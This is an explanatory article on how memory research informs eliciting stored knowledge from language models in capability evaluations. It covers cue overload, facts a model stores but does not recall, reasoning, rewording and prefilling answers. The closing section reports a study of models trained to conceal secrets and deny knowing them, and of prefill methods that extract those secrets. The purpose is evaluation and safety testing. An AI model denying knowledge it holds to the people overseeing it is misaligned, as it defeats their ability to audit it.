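The percentages are shares of targets recalled. The studied word was the best cue in both columns, but it did worse with many competitors than a strongly related new word did with few. Lu and Goh rotated the words through the conditions in their first experiment but could not rotate them through all six in this one, so some of the differences here may come from the words themselves.

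Nairne's most surprising prediction is that a better match can make recall worse. Neither experiment showed this. Poirier and colleagues looked for it in response times. Their students learned four nonsense words, each shown with three colored shapes. Two of the shapes belonged to that word alone, and the third also went with another word. At test, the students saw one or two shapes and picked the word as fast as they could. They were slower with one unique shape and one shared shape than with the unique shape alone. Two unique shapes did not reliably slow them, so the number of shapes was not the whole reason. A second experiment with first names and personality traits gave the same pattern.

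The students chose correctly more than 90% of the time in every condition of the first experiment. Adding a shared cue slowed them down but did not reliably reduce their accuracy. For someone testing whether a capability is present, that is a much weaker result than a failure to recall. The part-list experiments provide better evidence that an extra cue can cause such failures.

### The ratio rule

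Nairne's argument has a simple mathematical form, which Poirier and colleagues describe as a common choice rule in models of memory. The chance of retrieving a target is its strength to the cue, divided by the summed strengths of all the items to that cue, including the target:

P(target) = *s*(target) / [*s*(target) + *s*(competitor 1) + *s*(competitor 2) + …]

Here *s* is the strength of the link between the cue and an item. If a cue is linked equally strongly to ten items, each has a one in ten chance of being selected. Cue overload follows because each added item makes the denominator larger.

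Suppose a target has nine competitors and two possible cues. Cue A has a strength of 0.8 to the target, 0.2 to one competitor and 0.01 to each of the other eight. Cue B matches the target better, at 0.9, but has a strength of 0.6 to every competitor.

| Cue | Target | First competitor | Each of the other eight | Chance of retrieving the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.8 / 1.08 = 0.74 |
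| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 / 6.3 = 0.14 |
| A and B, strengths multiplied | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.72 / 0.888 = 0.81 |

Cue B matches the right answer better but works about a fifth as well. A perfect match of 1.0 would raise the chance of success only to 0.16, while halving the cue's strength to the competitors would raise it to 0.25. A tester with a cue like B should therefore work on excluding wrong answers before making the cue resemble the right one more closely.

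The last row depends on an assumption about how two cues combine, because the ratio rule covers only one. If the strengths multiply, adding cue B to cue A helps, because B is one and a half times as strong for the target as for any competitor. A cue equally strong for everything would change nothing, much as the category name did for Lu and Goh's students when all the targets were animals. But if the strengths add, the second cue sharply lowers the chance, to 1.7 / 7.38, or 0.23. So a tester can't use the ratio rule alone to predict whether adding a vague hint to a good prompt will help.

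The rule also assumes that a cue always brings something to mind. A cue with a strength of only 0.001 to the target and zero to everything else would get a perfect score, even though a person given that cue would probably recall nothing. The rule works better for comparing cues that all bring something to mind.

### Fan and interference in language models

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token with a ratio of the same form. It converts each token's score into a positive number and divides that number by the sum of these numbers over all tokens. Tokens therefore compete with one another, and the model always produces one, but it doesn't follow that facts compete in the same way.

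In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave models a version of Anderson's test. They put 32 sentences about people and places in the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then asked it about true and recombined pairs. Accuracy was 99.1% when each person and place appeared once and 91.5% when each appeared twice. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, showed a similar trend with lower scores, but they were run only once per condition.

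A larger experiment used made-up names for objects and locations, so that GPT-4.1 could not rely on what it had learned in training. The fan took seven values from 1 to 20. Each of five runs had 980 true pairs and 980 false pairs made by recombining them, for a total of 9,800 questions. As the fan rose from 1 to 20, the model still accepted nearly all the true pairs (97.0% at first and 98.8% at the end), but its acceptance of false pairs rose from 16.9% to 52.5%.

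The last figure should be read with caution, because the model studied 400 pairs at that level, and twenty objects and twenty locations make only 400 different pairs. Unless some of the studied pairs repeated, the false pairs must have included items from outside the level. But the rise began at a fan of three, so it doesn't depend on the last level alone.

The model did not reject more true pairs when the fan was high, as it should have if a high fan simply weakened each stored fact. An influential theory of the fan effect predicts such weakening because it divides a cue's strength among the facts linked to it. Cao and colleagues think a rival theory fits better, in which a pair seems familiar if its parts have appeared often, whether or not they appeared together. People show some of the same pattern. In one older experiment that the paper cites, false acceptance rose from 9% to 22% between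 a fan of one and a fan of four, but correct acceptance did not fall consistently. In another, people made more false acceptances and more false rejections.

The model accepted almost all the true facts but had trouble telling them from wrong combinations of familiar parts, so its overall accuracy fell from 89.3% to 74.0%. That is a weakness in a model that has to give correct instructions, but it is different from missing knowledge. Evaluators should report scores for true and false items separately, because overall accuracy alone might lead them to conclude that the model had retained fewer facts.

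Long conversations caused the same kind of error. GPT-4.1 answered all the questions of a run in one growing prompt, and its false acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in the first 280 questions to 64.9% in the last batch. Questions with different fans were shuffled together, so this rise does not explain the fan result, but it is a reason to ask each question in a fresh conversation.

Guo and colleagues tested three document retrievers, programs that search a collection of texts and pass the results to a language model. Given only a person's name, a retriever had to rank the right sentence first among all those about that person. DPR, a widely used retriever, did so 94.1% of the time with one sentence per person, 76.3% with two, 58.2% with four and 44.7% with eight. People's scores fell more slowly, but they were judging whole sentences as old or new, where guessing would give 50%. Guo and colleagues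 also fitted a rate of decline to each system. Their rate for people is about half what the paper's sensitivity scores imply, so the raw percentages are a safer guide. By the paper's own estimates, people were clearly less prone to interference than DPR, but not detectably less prone than the other two retrievers.

Both experiments concern material outside the model's weights. Cao and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, and the retrievers searched an outside collection. Interference in a prompt is fairly easy to deal with, because the tester can see every competing item and remove some. But a model may have read about thousands of software flaws during training, and a tester can't count how many of them will compete when the model answers a question, or remove them and test again. A model could handle one kind of competition well and the other badly, so the figures from these experiments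 do not transfer to knowledge learned in training.

### Broad prompts and specific ones

If the ratio rule holds for knowledge in the weights, broad prompts about a crowded domain should miss more than specific ones. Suppose a model knows fifty ways to attack a type of software, and a tester wants to find out whether it knows one in particular. A broad request for an attack might have a strength of 0.5 to each of the fifty, which gives the target attack a 2% chance. A question that describes the circumstances in which the target works might have a strength of 0.5 to it and 0.001 to each of the others, which gives it a chance of 0.5 / 0.549, or 91%. In a domain with only two attacks, the broad prompt would succeed half the time and the specific one almost always.

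It is optimistic to assume that all links to a cue are equally strong. Storm and Levy point out that even an item with a strong link to a cue is hard to retrieve if other items have stronger links. A broad prompt is likely to bring out the attacks that every textbook covers, while a rare attack could stay hidden through many attempts.

How much overload matters depends on what the tester is looking for. If all fifty attacks would do serious harm, the first answer to a broad prompt will reveal the danger, whichever attack it describes. Overload hides a danger only if the competing answers are harmless, or much less harmful. A broad prompt can also turn up something the tester had not thought of and so could not have asked about specifically. A sensible evaluation would use both kinds of prompt, with the answers to broad ones helping the tester choose more specific questions.

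A specific prompt may also leak the answer, since a close description of an attack makes it easier for a model to work the attack out rather than recall it. An evaluator could correct for this, as Tulving and Pearlstone did for guessing, by giving the same prompt to a similar model that had never learned about the attack and counting only the difference between the two models' scores. Supplying the first words of an answer narrows the possible answers even more than a detailed question does, and it carries the same risk.

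Neither Cao and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested dangerous capabilities or compared broad prompts with specific ones, so for such capabilities the prediction is still an inference from memory research. Researchers could test it directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would train copies of a model on the same harmless made-up procedure, each with two, ten or fifty others from the same invented field, and then ask every copy about that procedure using broad and specific prompts. The advantage of the specific prompts should grow with the number of procedures. If it stayed the same, crowding would not explain why the broad prompts failed.

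## Facts that language models store but do not produce

Outside testers can't see which text taught a commercial model a fact, but Wikipedia is a safe guess because developers usually include it in the training data. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia to work out which facts a model has stored and which of those it can recall. The researchers took 2,150 facts and had a language model write ten questions about each. They put every question to each of 13 models from Google and OpenAI, eight times with reasoning (text that a model writes before it answers) and eight times without.

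### Stored facts and known facts

One of the facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test whether a model has stored the fact, which the paper calls encoding. The first gives the model the start of the Wikipedia article, up to just before Paterson's name, and the model has to continue it. The second gives the same text followed by a question about the bassist.

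Four other questions omit the article and test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask for the bassist's name (the direct questions), and two ask which band Paterson formed (the reversed questions). Each pair has one question close to the article's wording and one in everyday language. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

A model passes a question if more than half of its answers are correct, leaving aside any that the grader could not mark as right or wrong. Calderon and colleagues then apply two rules:

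- A model has encoded a fact if it passes *at least one* of the two questions that include the article text, without reasoning.
- A model knows a fact if it passes *all four* of the open questions that don't include it.

The first rule resembles Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possession, under which one reasonable prompt is enough. The second is stricter than a capability test needs to be, because someone who wants a dangerous fact needs only one question that elicits it.

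| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Encoded, but known only with reasoning | Encoded, but not known even with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

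Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two of the strongest models of 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all facts and GPT-5 about 34%, although they had encoded them. Google's open-weight Gemma models differ mainly in size. Between the 1-billion-weight and the 27-billion-weight version, the share of all facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%. The share that it had encoded but could not recall even with reasoning rose from 13% to 32%, because a larger model encodes more facts that it can then fail to recall.

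The two rules make it easier for a fact to count as encoded than as known, which accounts for some of the gap. Suppose every question about a fact, with or without the article text, had an independent 90% chance of a pass. The fact would count as encoded 99% of the time but as known only 66% of the time, even though the article text was no better a cue than a plain question. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because the article text brought the facts out reliably: the strongest models still encoded nearly all of them when Calderon and colleagues raised the passing mark from half of the answers to practically all. But the size of the gap depends on the rules, and a quarter to a third is on the high side for a tester who would accept a single success.

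### Rare facts and reversed questions

According to the encoding specificity principle, a model should fail to answer a question more often the less the question resembles the text the model learned the answer from. Calderon and colleagues interpret two of their results this way.

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts, which came from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and 99.5% of the popular facts, which came from the most visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. The scoring rules exaggerate how much larger the gap is in recall than in encoding. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one question out of two, but as recalled only if it passes four out of four, so slight unreliability on every question lowers the recall score much more. Still, getting no answer about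 an obscure fact is weaker evidence that the model lacks it than getting no answer about a famous one.

The second result concerns the well-known reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact in one direction but can't produce it in the other. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. In an even simpler case from *RECALL* (2025), a model often fails when given a line of the US national anthem and asked for the line before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reversed question has to be fair, and that swapping two names doesn't always produce a fair question. The reverse of "Ann is Tom's mother" is "Tom is Ann's child", not "Tom is Ann's mother".

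Reversal failures seem to come from the order of words in the training text. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled experiments to separate the effect of word order from that of a model's grasp of inverse relations, such as parent and child, and traced the failures to word order. Training on both orders largely removed them.

In the Wikipedia test, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. Combined with the table above, these figures imply that GPT-5 failed in both directions on only about 8% of its encoded facts, so asking in both directions would have uncovered most of the facts it seemed not to know.

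When the questions were multiple-choice, the reversed ones were no longer harder. Nine of the 13 models did better on them than on the direct questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Random guessing can't explain this, because with four options a guesser has less than a 3% chance of getting more than half of eight answers right, and the model had to do so for two wordings. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had the link in both directions and failed only to recall it.

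The result points to a failure of access, but the models may not have stored the link in both directions. The options include the band's name, which is the cue that brings out the fact in the direction the model learned it. A model that had stored the fact only under "Love and Money" could go through the four bands and pick the one that fits. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found signs that even models whose training had removed the reversal curse stored the two directions separately. Some wrong options are also easy to eliminate. For example, one option in the Love and Money question is Friends Again, which the question itself mentions as a different band. Whether the link is stored in one direction or both, the fact is in the weights and the reversed question fails to bring it out.

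### Reasoning as a source of cues

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly, and at most 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. It helped more where recall was weaker. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

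Surprisingly, reasoning helps models recall facts such as a bassist's name, which can't be worked out. One possible explanation is that reasoning only makes a model's answers more varied, so that a right one turns up now and then. This seems to have happened with the Gemma models, which had no special training in reasoning and were only told to think step by step. They became more likely to give at least one right answer in eight attempts, but less likely to be right consistently. Models trained to reason improved on both measures, which more variety alone can't explain.

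Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps models recall facts, using models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off. They found two causes, the first of which is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy was still higher than without reasoning, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. On the first set, however, the longest runs of filler did worse than moderate ones, and filler never did as well as real reasoning.

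The second cause is that the model gives itself cues. Gemini 2.5 Flash misnamed the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got the name right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers then took the facts from that reasoning, removed the statement that gave the answer, and showed the model the rest with reasoning switched off, and it still answered correctly. Meaningless text of the same length did not help, and this difference appeared across both sets of questions. The researchers removed only statements that tied the answer to the question, so the right name could sometimes have remained elsewhere in a list. This leakage is less serious than a hint from a tester who knows the answer, because the model wrote the list itself.

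A model can also give itself bad cues. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% were right when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

Switching reasoning on may not be enough to get a model's best recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. Such models don't need the instruction for mathematics or coding, but without it they did not reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Reinforcement learning then improved models' access to their stored knowledge. If a model fails to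 recall a fact with its default reasoning, the tester has therefore tried a good cue, but probably not the best available.

### Right answers that never come out

Google and OpenAI do not release the weights of their best models, so Calderon and colleagues could study only the answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of three small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a work, which company makes a product, and which record label represents a musician. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, plus once with greedy decoding, and another language model marked the answers. If a model never gave the dataset's correct answer to a question, the researchers added it to the list of that model's answers to the question.

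They measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks the answers on this list. For one question, the measure is

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. It can be the probability that the model gives a certain answer, or that it calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the numbers the model computes while processing the question and answer. If the probe ranks answers better than any external score does, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

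One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma was most likely to answer "BMW". The list for Gemma had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma's output probabilities ranked only three of these pairs correctly. Asking it to judge each answer raised this to five, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

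The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its *K* was higher by a relative 40% on average, but by 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared in the samples, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

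This is a serious problem for testers who ask a model the same question repeatedly. If the right answer has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A thousand failures make it unlikely that *p* is above 0.3%, but they are weak evidence against smaller values. If *p* is one in 10,000, 1,000 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, and a tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the answer once. Later attempts also tend to produce little that is new. When Mistral answered questions about authors, the last 200 of its 1,000 answers raised the total probability of the answers it had given by only 0.003.

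A different cue can elicit answers that more attempts with the same cue can't, because it changes *p*. *Thinking to Recall* allowed models up to 100 attempts per question, with and without reasoning. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one right answer for every model on both question sets, and nearly doubled it in one case. If the missing answers had only needed more attempts, the gap should have closed as attempts increased, but it persisted and often widened. Similarly, Tulving and Pearlstone's students gained almost nothing from a second test with the same cues. A tester with 1,000 attempts should therefore spread them over many different prompts.

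### Whether the facts were really stored

Both papers infer storage from evidence that could have another explanation. In the Wikipedia test, a model might guess the fact from the article text. For example, the start of an article about a company in Johannesburg reveals the country. Calderon and colleagues had a language model reject such facts, and further checks kept only 12,031 of 33,709 candidates, from which they drew the final set. They also switched off reasoning in the encoding test so that a model could not work out the answer step by step.

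Their results include another rough check on guessing. Gemma 3 1B was given the same article text as the other models and got only 14% of the facts right, so the text alone does not give most answers away. A larger model may guess better, though, so its share of lucky guesses could be higher than the small model's. A cleaner control would use articles about events after a model's training ended, because every correct answer would have to be a guess.

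The probe could learn answers from its own training and add knowledge that the model never had. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on separate questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. A training question about whom one person married gives away the answer to a test question about their spouse, so they removed these overlaps too. They also left out relations that are easy to guess, such as a person's profession.

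A probe could also score well by detecting whether the model is familiar with a topic, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. To prevent this, the researchers trained it mainly on questions that the model could answer, each paired with one right answer and one plausible wrong answer that the model had produced. This also makes the 9% figure more convincing. The right answers in the training set were ones the model was likely to give, so a probe that had only learned to favor likely answers would have ranked a never-produced answer near the bottom.

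The controls do not rule out every shortcut. For instance, a probe that had learned to score real people's names above invented ones would sometimes rank the right spouse first even if the weights held no information about the marriage. The comparison with external scores is also incomplete, because the definition of hidden knowledge covers all possible external scores and the study tried three, with one wording per question. Gekhman and colleagues accept that a carefully written instruction might have done much better. Calderon and colleagues similarly suggest that the right prompt may bring out much of what looks like hidden knowledge.

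If a model fails a test but a probe picks out the right answers, the tester has good reason to keep looking for a prompt that gets the model to produce them. But even a perfect probe would not show that the model possesses the capability in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, because a probe only ranks answers that someone else has supplied.

### How far wording moves a score

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to the article's wording with questions in everyday language, and none showed a significant difference. This is surprising because two older models, both from 2023, were extremely sensitive to the wording or format of prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites differences of up to 76 points from small changes of format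 in Llama 2 13B.

Newer models are less sensitive to how a question is written, but they are still affected by it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each type.

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
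|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing errors | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters at the start or end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to most models' performance, which agrees with the Wikipedia test. Romanou and colleagues caution that a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by tidying them up.

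*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more alarming figure, from tests of eight open-weight models on about 20 rewordings of each of 1,500 problems in mathematics and general knowledge. On average, the share of problems a model solved under at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved under every wording. Mistral 7B solved 9% of a set of hard mathematics problems in their original wording, but 46.6% in at least one version.

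An average score can stay the same while many individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. This explains much of the difference between the two results. Calderon and colleagues compared overall success under two careful wordings, while Thakur and colleagues counted every problem on which at least one of about twenty wordings changed the outcome. For a dangerous capability test, the count of individual changes is more relevant, since one success may be enough to do harm.

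But the gap of 74.7 points overstates what rewording can reveal. The general knowledge problems were multiple-choice, and someone who guessed at random on a four-option question, with a fresh guess for each of 20 wordings, would have a more than 99% chance of being right at least once. The best-case scores of 90–97% on these problems are therefore hardly evidence of knowledge. Lucky guesses are much rarer in mathematics, where the model has to produce the answer, but twenty wordings still give it twenty attempts. Thakur and colleagues took one greedy answer per wording, so their figures don't show how many failures would have become successes if the model had answered the original question twenty times with ordinary sampling. Language models also wrote, checked and graded the rewordings, and nobody measured how often people would have agreed with them.

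None of these measurements involved dangerous capabilities, and *EvalSafetyGap* treats the effect of wording on safety tests as a concern that researchers still need to check. So far, the evidence gives testers more reason to change the kind of cue than to refine its wording. In the Wikipedia test, more natural wording made no detectable difference, while reversing the question or letting the model reason changed the result for a large share of the facts.

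## Supplying the first words of the answer

A prefill changes the cue more drastically by giving the model the beginning of its answer. This can change the rest of the answer, because the probability of each token depends on the question and all the answer tokens before it.

If an answer consists of the tokens t₁, t₂ and t₃, and the question is q, the probability of the whole answer is

P(answer) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × P(t₃ | q, t₁, t₂).

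If the three factors are 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, the model gives this answer less than 1% of the time, although it would usually finish the answer after the right first token. If the tester supplies t₁, the first factor drops out and the probability rises to 81%. A wrong first token lowers the probability, because the model then continues with whatever usually follows that token.

### Words on the tip of the tongue

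People have a similar problem when they are sure they know a word but can't produce it. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that this happens to nearly everyone, about once a week, and that people in this state can often give the word's first letter.

James and Burke (2000), in *Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, tested whether saying words with similar sounds aloud helps people recall a word. They asked 18 students and 18 older adults 80 general knowledge questions with rare one-word answers, such as "abdicate". People who couldn't answer said whether the word was on the tip of their tongue or unknown to them. They then did a seemingly unrelated task, reading ten words aloud and rating how hard each was to pronounce. For half the questions, five of the ten words shared sounds with the answer, as "truncate" does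 with "abdicate". Afterwards they tried the question again.

| First response | Students, unrelated words | Students, similar sounds | Older adults, unrelated words | Older adults, similar sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the tip of the tongue | 47.5 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 73.6 |
| Don't know | 2.1 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 7.3 |

The numbers are percentages of answers that people later recalled. Tip-of-the-tongue states were rare, so the figures in the first row are rough. Still, 21 of the 28 people whose recall differed between the two conditions did better after similar sounds.

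Similar sounds helped only when people felt they knew the word. James and Burke contrast this with a 1977 experiment in which the experimenter told people that the cue would sometimes rhyme with the answer. The rhymes helped as much after people answered "don't know" as in a tip-of-the-tongue state, probably because people used them to guess.

Most of the similar words in James and Burke's experiment did not share the answer's first sound. Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, used cue words that did share it, and people produced more answers after these cues than after cues related in meaning. Chang, Hu and Abrams (2022), in *The Tip-of-the-Mandarin Tongue*, note that in English the first syllable helps most when it is rare. Cue overload would predict this, since fewer words begin with a rare syllable.

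### One token of the answer

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent on 16 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's greedy answers to questions from three English datasets, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions, then asked again with the first token of the correct answer supplied. This cue gives away the whole of a one-token answer, so the main results cover only questions with longer answers, about 12,000 per model.

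| Model | Wrong without the cue | Share of wrong answers the cue fixed | Share of right answers the cue spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 93.8 | 21.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.4 | 48.6 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8 | 46.3 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3 | 44.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3 | 44.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.0 | 46.7 | 4.2 |

The numbers are percentages. Of all 16 models, the first in the table has the lowest share of fixed errors and the second has the highest. The cue fixed between 40% and 50% of errors for every model except the three weakest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue fixed about the same proportion of them. Another language model graded the answers. One of the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts and agreed with 93% of them. Most of the disagreements were over correct answers that the grader had rejected.

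Prefilling alone doesn't raise accuracy. A random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 percentage points on average. The most probable wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models that Sok and colleagues tested this way. A generic opening that only announced an answer changed the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by less than one point on each question set.

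A correct hint can lower accuracy if it comes in the wrong form. When Sok and colleagues gave that model only the first letter of the answer, as a separate token, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points. In one case, its answer changed from George Carlin to Gore Vidal. The model normally begins a name like "George" with a longer token, so a lone "G" led it toward names that usually begin with that token. When they instead let the model choose among all tokens starting with the right letter, accuracy rose by 10.5 points on a stricter measure. This fits encoding specificity well, because the letter was correct both times and only its match to the form the model had learned differed.

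### Recall or a good guess

A prefill that contains part of the answer can leak the answer. Sok and colleagues give the example of asking which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and adding that it starts with "P". A person who has no idea may still say Paris. Syllable cues raise the same problem in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon in older adults with subjective memory complaints*. Korean speakers named 69–78% of people correctly after these cues, but Korean names usually have three syllables, so the first and last syllables reveal more than 60% of the name.

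Some of the gain in the models looks like guessing. The cue fixed 65.5% of errors when the correct first token had ranked second to fifth, but it still fixed 30.3% when more than a thousand other tokens had ranked higher. By contrast, James and Burke's cues did almost nothing for people who said they didn't know the answer, though a token's low rank is a much cruder sign of ignorance than a person's own report.

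Other evidence points to recall. The researchers had two Llama models answer each question 16 times with step-by-step reasoning and no cue. The smaller model got the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had fixed, compared with 59% of all errors. For the larger model, the figures were 62% and 47%. Part of this overlap is expected, because both methods tend to work on easy questions and 16 attempts give a model 16 chances to guess correctly.

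Sok and colleagues therefore designed a more direct control, which they call crossed cues. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's own likely first tokens, and paired questions of the same general type, such as two that both ask for a place. They prefilled the answer to each question twice, once with its own correct first token and once with its partner's. They matched the pairs so that the model had assigned the two tokens similar probabilities, within a factor of 2.7. In the Olympic example, the model would get "P" once and "L", as in London, once. If the model is only guessing, it should complete both with similar confidence.

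The four models tested abandoned their original answer about as often after the wrong start as after the correct one, so a change of answer is not evidence of knowledge. But they were more confident in the continuation of the correct start than in that of the wrong start for 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

To see what this preference is worth, the researchers let each model's confidence choose between the two starts and counted the right answers.

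| Model | No cue | Start chosen by confidence | Correct start supplied | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3 | 25.3 | 30.1 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.9 | 29.5 | 35.7 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.6 | 25.3 | 31.1 | 70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.7 | 25.8 | 34.2 | 57 |

The first three columns show the percentage of answers that were exactly correct, and the last is calculated from them. Guessing could therefore still explain between 30% and 70% of the gain, depending on the model. The largest model's share is low partly because it had many right answers to lose. A wrong start almost never led to a right answer, so choosing between the two starts at random would have reduced that model's score to about 18%, and choosing by its confidence did much better.

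Even the recovered part may include some guessing. A borrowed start may not begin any answer that fits the question, whereas a correct start always does. A model that knows which cities are plausible hosts, but not which one hosted, would then be more confident after the correct start. Sok and colleagues reduced this problem for one Llama model by matching narrower types, such as cities with cities, and the preference for correct starts weakened only slightly, from 72% of pairs to 69%. But a start taken from another city's name may still not begin the name of any city that could have hosted the 1900 Olympics. As in the Wikipedia test, questions about events after a model's training ended would make a cleaner control.

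The models also rarely found the correct start on their own. The researchers had the 8-billion-weight Llama model try 36 openings for each question, one for each letter and digit. At least one opening led to the right answer on 64.2% of questions. But when the model chose among its 36 answers by their probability, it got only 52.2% right, compared with 50.0% for its ordinary answers. When its original first letter was wrong, the model was more confident in the continuation of the correct letter than in the typical alternative 83% of the time, but more confident in it than in its own first choice only 40% of the time.

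### Openings that carry no answer

A prefill can also just commit the model to a cooperative reply, for example by opening with an agreement to answer. This changes the model's stance toward the question without adding any information about the answer, so leakage is much less of a concern.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested such openings on models with known secrets. They trained three families of models, each of which used a piece of knowledge but denied having it or refused to reveal it:

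- One gave hints about a secret word but never said it.
- One followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but would not say what the instruction was.
- One answered questions as if it knew the user was a woman, or in another version a man, but denied knowing the user's gender.

The researchers asked each model directly for its secret in many ways. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from the reply and whatever an elicitation method had added. Some methods used only text, while others read the numbers in the model's internal states and turned them into words or short descriptions for the auditor.

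| Method | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Many examples of an assistant revealing secrets | 2 | 18 | 56 |
| Random noise added to internal states | 1 | 17 | 57 |
| Best of four methods that read internal states | 4 | 52 | 87 |
| Prefilled start of the model's reply | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Prefilled start of the user's next message | 7 | 97 | 98 |

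The numbers for the word and the gender are success rates in percent. Those for the instruction are ratings, out of 100, of how close the best of five guesses came to its meaning. Random guessing would score 50 on gender. An opening that always drew the same answer would also score 50, because the results are averaged over models trained on each gender.

On the encoded instruction, both kinds of prefill clearly beat every method that read internal states. They also beat those methods on the user's gender, but by a smaller margin. Nothing worked well on the secret word. The model rarely refused after a prefill, but it usually gave a wrong word. Cywiński and colleagues think training had suppressed the particular English word, because the success rate rose sharply when they combined the prefill with a request for the word in another language, though that request had failed on its own.

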